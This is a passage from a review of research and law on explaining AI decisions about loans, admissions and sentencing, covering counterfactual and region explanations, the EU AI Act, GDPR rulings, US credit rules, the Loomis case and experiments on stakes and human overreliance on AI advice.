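Ramon and colleagues had predicted this difference from research showing that people prefer to think about what caused an event rather than what would have prevented it. A rejected applicant can learn from a counterfactual how to get the loan, while a successful applicant who reads "with a lower income, you would have been refused" learns about a refusal that did not happen.

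This study is one of the few that varied the stakes while keeping the task the same. The pattern of preferences was similar whether the loan was for a house or a laptop. The outcome of the application made a much clearer difference. However, respondents were choosing for an imagined customer, and someone who has just been refused a mortgage may have different preferences.

People also preferred explanations with six features to those with three in every condition except the refused laptop loan, where the difference was not significant. They preferred specific features to general ones in all four conditions. Many counterfactual methods are designed to mention as few features as possible, so their explanations may give applicants less detail than they want.

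Ramon and colleagues did not test whether people understood the explanations they preferred. The counterfactuals were sentences while the rankings included numerical weights, so some respondents may have chosen based on the format rather than the kind of reason given.

### Targets and ranges

A rejected applicant who wants to reapply needs to know which changes would be enough. Most counterfactuals give a single point, such as an exact income. Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns $4,000 a month and asks for $150,000. A point counterfactual might be that she would have been approved if she had earned $4,600 a month and asked for $140,000.

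If she finds a job that pays $4,500 and asks to borrow $135,000, she cannot tell from this whether she would be approved. She cannot even be sure about an income of $4,800, because a complex model may approve her at one income and refuse her at a slightly higher one. A region counterfactual gives her a range for each feature, such as an income between $4,400 and $6,000 with a loan between $120,000 and $142,000. If every combination inside the region leads to approval, she knows that the new job and the smaller loan would be enough.

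In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues compared the two types of explanation in a study of 252 people who played loan applicants. They trained a random forest to approve or reject loans based on the applicant's income, the co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Participants saw explanations of rejected applications as numbers, sentences or a visual display, and answered twelve questions about recourse.

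People who saw regions answered more questions correctly than people who saw points. They also gave more confident answers and felt they understood the system better. The choice between numbers, sentences and visuals affected how quickly people responded but not how much they understood. VanNostrand and colleagues had expected regions to do better because a region contains many points and so gives the applicant more information. They cite an earlier loan experiment by Bove and colleagues, in which seeing several counterfactual points improved understanding more than seeing one.

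In this study, people who felt they understood the system, or who answered more confidently, tended to score better. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the white-box interfaces raised people's scores but not their ratings of their own understanding. The match between confidence and actual understanding matters for recourse because an applicant who is confidently wrong may spend months on a change that does not help.

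A region where every case is approved is also a rule without exceptions. Unlike the rules that loan officers saw in Cau and Spano's experiment, it describes the result the applicant wants, not the one she received. An Anchors rule for her refusal might be "income below $4,300 and loan above $145,000", but she could not learn from it what would happen outside those limits. The success of regions therefore suggests that applicants can benefit from rules that describe approval.

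The benefit of giving applicants a region instead of a single target depends on a guarantee that every point in the region leads to approval. VanNostrand and colleagues used a method called FACET, which provides this guarantee, and they note that several other methods for producing regions do not. Without it, an applicant could meet every condition and be refused again, and a region that looks safe could mislead her more than a single target would.

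Even with the guarantee, an applicant who understands a region still has to change her circumstances to reach it. The participants answered questions about mock decisions and did not have to find a better-paid job or save for a larger deposit. The guarantee also applies only to the model that FACET examined. If the lender retrains its model while the applicant is looking for work, she may reach the required income and still be rejected because the region has changed.

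## What the law requires of explanations

A lender who refuses a loan may have to give reasons, and a judge who sends someone to prison usually must. The legal stakes and the kind of explanation that would satisfy the law therefore differ between the tasks.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including university admissions, according to INNOQ's *Annex III*. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* also lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The list covers tools that police or prison authorities use to assess someone's risk of reoffending. It has a separate entry for tools that help courts apply the law to the facts of a case, so a score like COMPAS would probably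 be high-risk whether a judge or a prison officer used it.

Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that a listed system poses too little risk of harm to count as high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning systems that use personal data to evaluate someone automatically, so it is unlikely to help a provider that scores borrowers, applicants or prisoners. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on this exception for profiling.

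Credit scoring is on the list because it affects access to money, housing, electricity and telephone services, and because it can discriminate, according to a recital in the same *AI Act Documents*. A fraud system that blocks someone's bank account can do similar harm, but the duties for credit scoring don't apply to it. The retailer's system in the fraud experiments would probably fall outside the list even without the exception, because it assessed orders rather than borrowers.

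Article 5 bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. A tool that predicted crime from a man's age, address and personality test alone would be illegal, but one that helps prison staff who also consider his convictions and conduct is probably legal, though still high-risk. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left it unchanged.

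### Human oversight and the right to an explanation

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.

The article mentions tools for interpreting the output but does not require a rule, a counterfactual or an attribution. It also sets no limit on overreliance that a provider could test against. It warns about following bad advice but not about rejecting good advice. A provider could therefore supply an explanation that makes staff more suspicious of every recommendation, right or wrong, and claim that it helps them resist automation bias.

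Article 86 applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it does not cover systems for critical infrastructure.

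In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028. The delay also covers Article 14, so providers of systems that assess loan applications, admissions or the risk of reoffending have until December 2027 to comply.

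Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties and the Omnibus did not amend it. But few people, if any, can use it yet, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, these rules would let a private bank keep an old credit model unchanged and never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

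The Omnibus also postponed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case. Even if a court took a broader view of Article 86 and enforced it now, many people would not know they had a reason to ask for an explanation.

### Credit scores under the GDPR

European borrowers already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

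People can keep these rights even when a human is involved in the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this happens when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to give someone a contract. Reliance, which the experiments measure, therefore affects whether Article 22 applies. An applicant may have more rights if the loan officer almost always accepts the score than if the officer regularly departs from it.

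In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

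An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The expert also wanted scores calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used, however complex the system is. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does not meet this requirement, because most people could not understand either.

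The judgment then suggests something close to a counterfactual. The Austrian court could find an explanation clear enough if it told the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This supports *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which recommended counterfactuals for the GDPR eight years earlier. But the Court offered this as one possibility and did not require it. A single counterfactual may also be incomplete, since it need not name all the data the system used.

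The main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest a decision, which is different from helping them get a better result next time (recourse). Suppose a woman was denied a contract that she would have received if she had lived in another district. Software designed for recourse might leave this out because it is unreasonable to expect her to move. Yet this could be the most useful fact for her lawyer, who might argue that her address should not have counted.

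Companies cannot refuse all explanation just by calling their model a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

These rights also have limits. The GDPR does not generally apply when police, prosecutors or prison authorities process data to deal with crime, because that processing has its own EU directive. A retailer's automatic refusal of an ordinary purchase may not affect the customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, although a blocked bank account might. EU lawmakers are also negotiating a separate package on data rules, and Freshfields reported in July 2026 that agreement was expected in the first half of 2027.

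### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

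This closely resembles a short list of negative attributions. The commentary even describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a points-based score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. As with SHAP, the choice of baseline can change the answer. In this invented example, applicants need 60 points for a loan:

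| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Credit history | 15 | 28 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 63 | 67 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on credit history when compared with people who just passed, by 13 points, and on income when compared with all applicants, by 15 points. Both comparisons follow an approved method, but neither identifies a change that would get her the loan, because closing the gap in credit history would bring her to only 53 points and closing the gap in income would bring her to 55.

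A counterfactual could show her which combination of changes would bring her score to 60. US law does not require the lender to provide one, and the lender could not safely send one in place of the reasons for the refusal. If the easiest way to reach 60 points were to stay longer in her job, the counterfactual might leave out her credit history, even though it was a principal reason for the refusal.

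The reasons must also be the real ones. Suppose a loan officer overrides a favourable score because the applicant's payslip looks forged. An attribution for the score would be accurate but would not explain the refusal. With complex models, a feature may also have a large attribution for the score without affecting the decision, as in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' example. A lender that copied its reasons from these attributions could give the applicant a false one.

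### Sentencing with a secret formula

A convicted defendant may have less access to the reasoning behind a score than a rejected borrower does. The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these ratings when refusing probation, and sentenced him to terms including six years in prison.

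Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its developer, Northpointe, kept the weights secret. The court upheld the sentence. The court considered that he had enough opportunity to dispute the assessment because he could see the scores and check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including one that recorded 12 earlier arrests.

Checking the inputs has limited value without some idea of how the system uses them. If one of the 12 arrests were an error, Loomis could correct it but could not show whether it had affected his score. A counterfactual with 11 arrests would show this without revealing the weights. Loomis and the state also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and neither could settle the matter because the method was secret. Changing only the recorded gender would at least have shown whether it affected his result.

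The court did not require such explanations, but it limited how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about five matters:

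- The developer has kept the method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population.
- The developer did not design it for sentencing.

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, concurring judge Shirley Abrahamson wrote that a sentencing court should put a meaningful account of its reasoning on the record. The ruling binds only Wisconsin courts, so other states may allow more or less.

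### Matching explanations to duties

The duties ask for different things, and none of the three kinds of explanation fits them all.

| Duty | Decisions it mainly affects here | What the person must receive or the court must give | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Automated loan and admissions decisions | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Counterfactual with a list of the data used |
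| AI Act, Article 86 | Loans, admissions and reoffending | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Rule or attribution, plus the organisation's own account |
| US credit law | Loan refusals | Specific principal reasons | Attribution |
| *Loomis* | Sentencing in Wisconsin | Reasons for the sentence that do not depend on the score | None of the three |

A rule could also help under the GDPR. The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* cites official guidance that lets a company explain the "criteria relied on", and a rule can state these directly. A rule could help an applicant find out whether the company treats similar people alike. But Geng and colleagues showed that an Anchors rule allows exceptions, so a company that presented such a rule as a fixed policy could mislead the applicant. A rule may also reveal more of a company's trade secrets than a counterfactual about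 one person would.

Attributions are easier to fit into a standard letter, but different methods can produce different reasons for the same decision, as Jesus and colleagues found with fraud scores. If methods disagreed in the same way about a loan, the lender could choose which reasons to send. The applicant could not tell whether it had chosen the most accurate method or the one that produced the least embarrassing reasons.

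All three kinds of explanation cover a model's output, while Article 86 and *Loomis* also concern what people did with it. Suppose an admissions officer rejects a student whom the model rated highly. Even a perfect explanation of the rating would not explain the rejection. The university would need to record the officer's reasons, ideally before anyone asked for them, since people may invent a better justification afterwards.

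### Whether legal duties change behaviour

A legal duty can change decisions, but the effect may not last. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The study concerns a duty to consider a score, so it does not show what would happen if judges had to read or give an explanation of one.

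Court records can show how a judge responded to a warning about risk scores in a single case. The report on Loomis warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The trial judge still cited the score when he ruled out probation. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that the score had carried little or no weight. That may be true, but the judge had an obvious reason to defend his sentence, and nobody can observe the sentence he would have given without the score.

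The Wisconsin court also predicted, without offering evidence, that its warnings would help judges decide how much weight to give COMPAS. The warnings might instead make judges ignore useful scores along with bad ones, or judges might stop reading them because they appear in every report.

In the Austrian case, a court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its assessment properly, and the decision became final. The company gave the woman no further information, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the order decided that the company had already done enough. More than five years after the 2019 ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union was still explaining what she should receive. The case shows that people may struggle to use a right to an explanation even after winning in court, though one dispute cannot show how most companies behave.

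A duty to give applicants reasons might make lenders pay more attention to those reasons. Chan found that people with money at stake were more likely to avoid explanations that could reveal discrimination, and a lender who must write to the applicant can't avoid them as easily. But Chan's participants had no such duty, so this remains conjecture. The lender might also have software write the letter, and then the loan officer would never need to read it.

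The AI Act could provide better evidence. From December 2027, its human oversight rules will apply to a bank's new credit models but not to its fraud department. Researchers could measure how often staff in each department accept wrong advice before and after that date. If overreliance fell only among the credit staff, the law would be a plausible cause, provided the bank had not also changed their training, workload or software.

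## Experiments that raise the stakes

An experiment can change the consequences of a mistake while keeping the job the same, whereas a comparison of a bank's credit and fraud departments would still involve two different jobs. Few researchers have run such experiments, and even fewer have varied the explanation at the same time.

### Diagnosing invented creatures

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked online participants to diagnose an invented bone disease in fictional creatures called Blockies from computer-generated X-rays. Each creature has eight blocks and varies in features such as shape, colour and posture. It has the disease if it shows at least two of the listed symptoms.

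The AI was MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. It correctly diagnosed 90% of X-rays that resembled its training data, but only 69% when the creatures' bodies were tilted and turned more widely. Johnson used these harder X-rays for the experiment. Participants diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then the same 40 in a different order with the AI's advice, which was wrong on 12. People in pilot tests had not noticed the repetition.

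| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and a warning on the screen |
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy range for a partial bonus | 60–75% | 75–90% |
| People analysed | 24 | 28 |

Everyone received £4.50 in the end, but participants did not know this while they worked.

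Johnson expected raised stakes to make people slower, more accurate, less trusting and less prone to overreliance. With AI advice, the raised-stakes group took longer over each X-ray, as expected (by 0.44 standard deviations), but accuracy and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Contrary to the prediction, overreliance was higher in the raised-stakes group, with a small to medium effect (r = 0.27).

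The payment rules make it more surprising that the raised-stakes group caught fewer of the AI's errors. Someone who copied every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, which was enough for part of the bonus in the low-stakes group but not in the raised-stakes group. The raised-stakes group therefore had more reason to look for errors.

Johnson's measure of overreliance counts every wrong answer on the 12 X-rays that the AI misdiagnosed, including errors that people had already made alone. Relative self-reliance excludes those earlier errors. Its median was 0.42 with low stakes and 0.33 with raised stakes, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .054). The evidence that the AI caused more errors when the stakes were raised is therefore weaker than the evidence that people made more errors on these X-rays.

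### What the extra time achieved

Johnson then examined the cases in which a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong. The analysis estimated the odds that the participant would keep the right answer:

log-odds = a + b·T + c·S + d·T·S

T is the time spent on the X-ray, in standard deviations from the average, and S is 1 for raised stakes and 0 for low stakes. The model also accounted for differences between participants and between X-rays. The interaction term d measures how much raised stakes changed the effect of time.

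The estimated odds ratios were 3.09 for time, 0.48 for stakes and 0.32 for the interaction. In the low-stakes group, one standard deviation of extra time multiplied the odds of keeping the right answer by 3.09. In the raised-stakes group it multiplied them by 3.09 × 0.32, which is about 1, so extra time made almost no difference.

The table converts these ratios to percentages, assuming that people with low stakes who took an average amount of time kept the right answer in half the cases.

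| Time spent | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 50% | 32% |
| One standard deviation above average | 76% | 32% |

Johnson concludes that people with raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The estimates support a weaker claim, that extra time protected people from wrong advice only when the stakes were low. This too is uncertain because the 95% interval for the interaction runs from 0.13 to 0.78. With the other estimates unchanged, extra time would have hurt the raised-stakes group at one end of that range and helped it at the other. People also chose how long to take, and they may have spent longer on the X-rays that confused them most.

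Taking longer also had a drawback in the low-stakes group. When participants' initial answer was wrong and the AI was right, an extra standard deviation of time multiplied the odds that they would adopt its advice by 0.58. Thinking for longer seems to have made these participants stick to their own view, whether or not it was correct.

### Why pressure might lead people to defer

Johnson offers several possible reasons, including uncertainty. The symptoms are hard to judge, so a participant who looks longer may be no surer than before, and someone who fears an expensive mistake may see the AI as the safer choice.

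Another is decision inertia, the tendency to let an existing option stand instead of making an active choice. The AI's recommendation was already on the screen, so participants could simply let it stand. They could not as easily do that with their own earlier diagnosis if they did not recognise the X-ray.

The third is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for an outcome when someone or something else shares the decision. A participant who leaves a dying creature untreated on the AI's advice can partly blame the AI. Unlike moral wiggle room, this does not require anyone to avoid information.

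The experiment did not test these reasons, and they need different remedies. An explanation that pointed to a visible symptom might help someone who was unsure but would do little for someone who wanted to share the blame. Asking people to justify their answers might reduce blame-sharing without making the symptoms any clearer.

The study gave advice without explanations, so it cannot show whether raised stakes change how people respond to explanations. The money, the description of the disease and the accuracy target changed together, so any of them could have caused the difference. Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5 (p = .69), so the low-stakes group may not have felt that the stakes were low. The study had only 52 participants, and its result needs replication.

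### When higher pay reduced overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found the opposite effect. In the fourth of their five studies, 114 people looked for the exits of difficult mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Each person earned $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. Half of the participants saw only the AI's answer, while the rest also saw its route highlighted on the maze.

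Higher pay and the highlighted route both reduced overreliance. On the scale of the statistical analysis, the effect was 0.93 for pay (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46) and 2.47 for the route (1.72 to 3.36). The highlight shows the AI's proposed solution, not how much each part of the maze influenced the AI's answer, so it is not a saliency explanation. When the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall, which anyone who followed the line could see.

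Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit. In simplified form, a person checks when

q × B > C

where q is the chance that checking will reveal an error, B is the reward for a right answer, and C is the effort of checking, expressed in money. Suppose that q is 0.25, and that an explanation lowers C from 5 cents to 1 cent.

| Reward | Expected gain from checking | Without explanation | With explanation |
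|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.25 cents | Copies the AI | Copies the AI |
| 10 cents | 2.5 cents | Copies the AI | Checks |
| 50 cents | 12.5 cents | Checks | Checks |

In this invented example, the explanation matters only at the middle reward. Explanations would look more useful if the reward rose from 1 cent to 10, and useless if it rose again to 50. Real people would not switch so sharply, but on this account there is no reason to expect higher stakes to always strengthen or always weaken the effect of an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues had the data to look for such a pattern, but they analysed pay and explanations in separate models, so their published results do not show whether pay changed the effect of explanations.

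The two experiments may disagree because checking is more effective in a maze. A person who traces the route will find the mistake, but someone who studies a Blocky for longer may still not know whether a posture counts as a symptom. In that case, q in the formula is close to zero, so a larger reward gives little reason to check. This could explain why higher stakes did not reduce overreliance in Johnson's experiment, but not why they increased it.

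In the maze study, the reward for each answer rose fifty-fold, and every participant experienced both levels. Johnson tripled a single bonus for the whole task, and each participant knew of only one level.

In another of the maze studies, the highlight turned blue where the AI's route crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice. A bar chart of a defendant's risk factors has no comparable visible sign that the advice is wrong.

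### How long people look at explanations

An explanation can make checking easier only if people read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* measured this with 283 participants who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. The stated purpose was to direct extra support to students who needed it. The experiment used the two-step workflow, and the AI was right on 11 of the 15 students. Three groups also saw attributions, shown as coloured highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or written text.

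In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and any explanation before deciding. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

These people were not necessarily careless, because the hidden instruction came with the easiest student in the set, for whom the AI's advice matched every participant's first answer. Across all the students, people took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people hurried through the easy cases.

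The explanations that participants spent longer on also persuaded them more. Participants spent four times as long on advice with a text explanation as on advice without an explanation, and about three times as long on advice with a bar chart. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, texts multiplied the odds of switching to its advice by 6.5 and charts by 4.9. But the extra time didn't make people with no experience of AI much better at telling good advice from bad. Those who read texts switched to right advice 76.7% of the time and to wrong advice 73.3% of the time.

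The experiment did not vary the stakes, but it casts doubt on the common hope that decision-makers will use explanations well once they have a strong enough reason to read them. A judge who spends longer on a written explanation may only become more convinced by it.

### Wanting explanations and giving them up

Most research on stakes has measured people's opinions. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) asked people to judge descriptions of AI in lower-stakes and higher-stakes decisions. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and more technically competent when the stakes were lower, but equally reliable in both. Johnson observed that people followed AI more in serious decisions, though one might expect them to follow it less if they trust it less.

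Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, studied the demand for explanations in seven surveys with 2,475 people in total. They defined an explainable AI as one whose decisions people can understand in non-technical terms. In the first survey, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in a range of uses, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between an AI that decides and one that only recommends (p = .189).

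Parole differs from photo albums in many ways besides stakes. Two further surveys, with representative samples of 258 people in the US and 246 in the UK, found the same pattern but also could not separate the effect of stakes from those other differences. The researchers therefore wrote four versions of each of five uses, including hiring, insurance claims and vaccine allocation. The versions combined high or low stakes with high or low scarcity of the resource.

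On a five-point scale, the 84 people who rated all the versions considered explainability 0.85 points more important when the stakes were high and 0.49 points more important when the resource was scarce. The two effects were independent, so people wanted reasons for the allocation of a scarce resource even when the stakes were low.

Another survey asked 112 participants to use a slider to choose between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average, they preferred accuracy, and more strongly when stakes or scarcity were high. A repeat with 1,344 Americans, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, gave the same result, but the effect of stakes was tiny (0.06 standard deviations). People seem to respond to stakes mainly when they can compare high stakes with low.

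Kim and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this, because their participants wanted a larger gain in accuracy before giving up explanations when the imagined use was riskier. But the gains they asked for were modest, whereas one end of the slider offered an AI that was "not at all accurate", which few people would want for allocating vaccines even if its explanations were good. People may value explanations more in serious decisions and still refuse to accept many extra errors to get them.

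Nussberger and colleagues also warn that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have made accuracy more attractive. Their surveys measured attitudes, and people do not always act on their attitudes. In Chan's loan experiment, fewer than half of the participants looked at an explanation when given the choice.

### From loans to films

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) examined which kinds of explanation people want. It compared six styles in six scenarios, including a refused loan, a medical decision, driving and a film recommendation. The analysis covers 698 people who responded in 2022. Each read about one scenario, then ranked the six styles and rated how useful and how demanding each one was. Participants were told that the AI was reliable and accurate, so they did not have to detect errors.

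People generally preferred complete explanations. For the refused loan, they favoured counterfactuals and comparisons with other people who had received a different result.

Higher stakes are only one possible reason for this change. An applicant who is refused naturally wonders what would have led to an approval, whereas someone who gets a film recommendation has no such question. Ramon and colleagues varied the size of the loan and the outcome of the application separately, and found that the outcome affected preferences more clearly. Participants imagined themselves as the applicant, so their preferences are a poor guide to what would help a loan officer.

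### Varying stakes and explanations together

To find out whether stakes change the effect of an explanation, researchers need to vary both the stakes and the explanation within one task. If they compare rules with counterfactuals only in a high-stakes task, they cannot know whether the result would hold at lower stakes.

*The context of AI transformation* used written scenarios about organisations to vary both the stakes and whether the AI would explain itself. Some participants read that an AI tool would explain its reasoning or its training, and others read that it would not. Nobody had to interpret an actual explanation. In one scenario, the organisation was hiring either 4 people from 50 applicants or 400 from 5,000. The second decision affects many more people, but each applicant still has an 8% chance of a job, so the individual stakes are the same. The study examined how ethical the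 AI seemed and whether people would trust and use it, not how well they would catch its errors.

The maze study is closer, because people made decisions and could lose money. But it compared only one kind of explanation with none, and the stakes were purely financial. No published experiment appears to test rules, counterfactuals and attributions at two levels of stakes and measure overreliance.

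The number of participants required may be one reason. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate is less precise than that of a simple effect. If researchers divide N people equally among four groups (with or without an explanation, at low or high stakes), and σ is the standard deviation within each group, the standard errors are:

simple effect of the explanation: 2σ / √N

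change in that effect when stakes rise: 4σ / √N

Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a simple effect of the same size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation at p < .05, the researchers would need about 500 people, or 125 per group. Testing all three kinds of explanation against none at both levels of stakes requires eight groups, or about 1,000 people. That is nearly 20 times Johnson's sample, but fewer than Nussberger and colleagues recruited for a single survey.

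## How image results compare with results on people's cases

Most of the evidence comes from tasks that differ in many ways besides stakes. The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Task | Study | Participants | Explanations tested | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Cau and colleagues, 2023 | 659 lay people | Heatmaps, captions, similar examples | Lower with captions and examples when the AI was certain | Higher with examples when the AI was certain |
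| Photographs | Nguyen and colleagues, 2021 | 320 lay people | Heatmaps, similar photographs | Similar photographs helped with everyday objects but not with dogs | Unclear |
| Birds | Kim and colleagues, 2021 | 50 lay people per study | Heatmaps | No group without explanations | People accepted 67% of wrong labels, with no comparison group |
| Reoffending | Alufaisan and colleagues, 2021 | 150 lay people | Rules | No change detected | No change in agreement detected |
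| Reoffending | Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023 | 559 lay people | Attributions, counterfactuals | No gain over the score alone | Better forecasts on wrong scores with diverse counterfactuals |
| Pretrial release | Yacoby and colleagues, 2022 | 8 judges | Counterfactuals | Not measured | Decisions did not change |
| Fraud | Amarasinghe and colleagues, 2024 | 3 analysts | Attributions | No change detected | Unclear |
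| Loans | Cau and Spano, 2025 | 288 lay people | Rules, counterfactuals, attributions, similar examples | No clear difference between groups | Possibly fewer errors on wrong advice with counterfactuals |
| Admissions | Cheng and colleagues, 2019 | 199 lay people | Attribution chart, interactive display | Understanding improved, but nobody made decisions | Not measured |

Explanations seldom raised accuracy in either kind of task. Counterfactuals may have helped people handle wrong advice about defendants and loans, but none of the image studies in the table tested them, so it is unknown whether they would also help with images.

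### Answers that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. The paper's measure of success is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, the highlighted routes let people verify the answer because anyone can see whether a route crosses a wall.

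Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In five, it did, in tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. The other 24 included image classification, reoffending, fraud and lending. In 21 of these, the person and the AI together did not beat the better of the two. In the other three they did, but they had also done so without explanations.

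The pattern fits the argument perfectly, perhaps because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were public. It is easier to call an explanation verifiable when it is known to have worked. They also list the rules from Alufaisan and colleagues' study under feature importance. None of the five successes involved a decision about a person.

The argument does not favour any one format, since a highlight can be enough to check some answers but not others. If the AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence confirming it in a trusted source, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still has to read to the end, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

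### An image and a defendant

The argument about verifiability fits the photograph experiment. People could check whether a bird was a lorikeet by comparing it with photographs of real ones, but lay people cannot tell two nearly identical dog breeds apart that way. A heatmap does not allow this check, because it can show that the bird's head raised the score for "lorikeet" but not what the bird is. Verifiability therefore explains why the results differed between the two image tasks, which both had low stakes.

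For the invented defendant, who is 22 and has 4 priors, the judge can check that the rule applies to him, that the counterfactual is correct, and that the attributions add up to his score of 22. These checks confirm how the system reached "high risk", but neither they nor a better explanation could confirm a forecast about his future.

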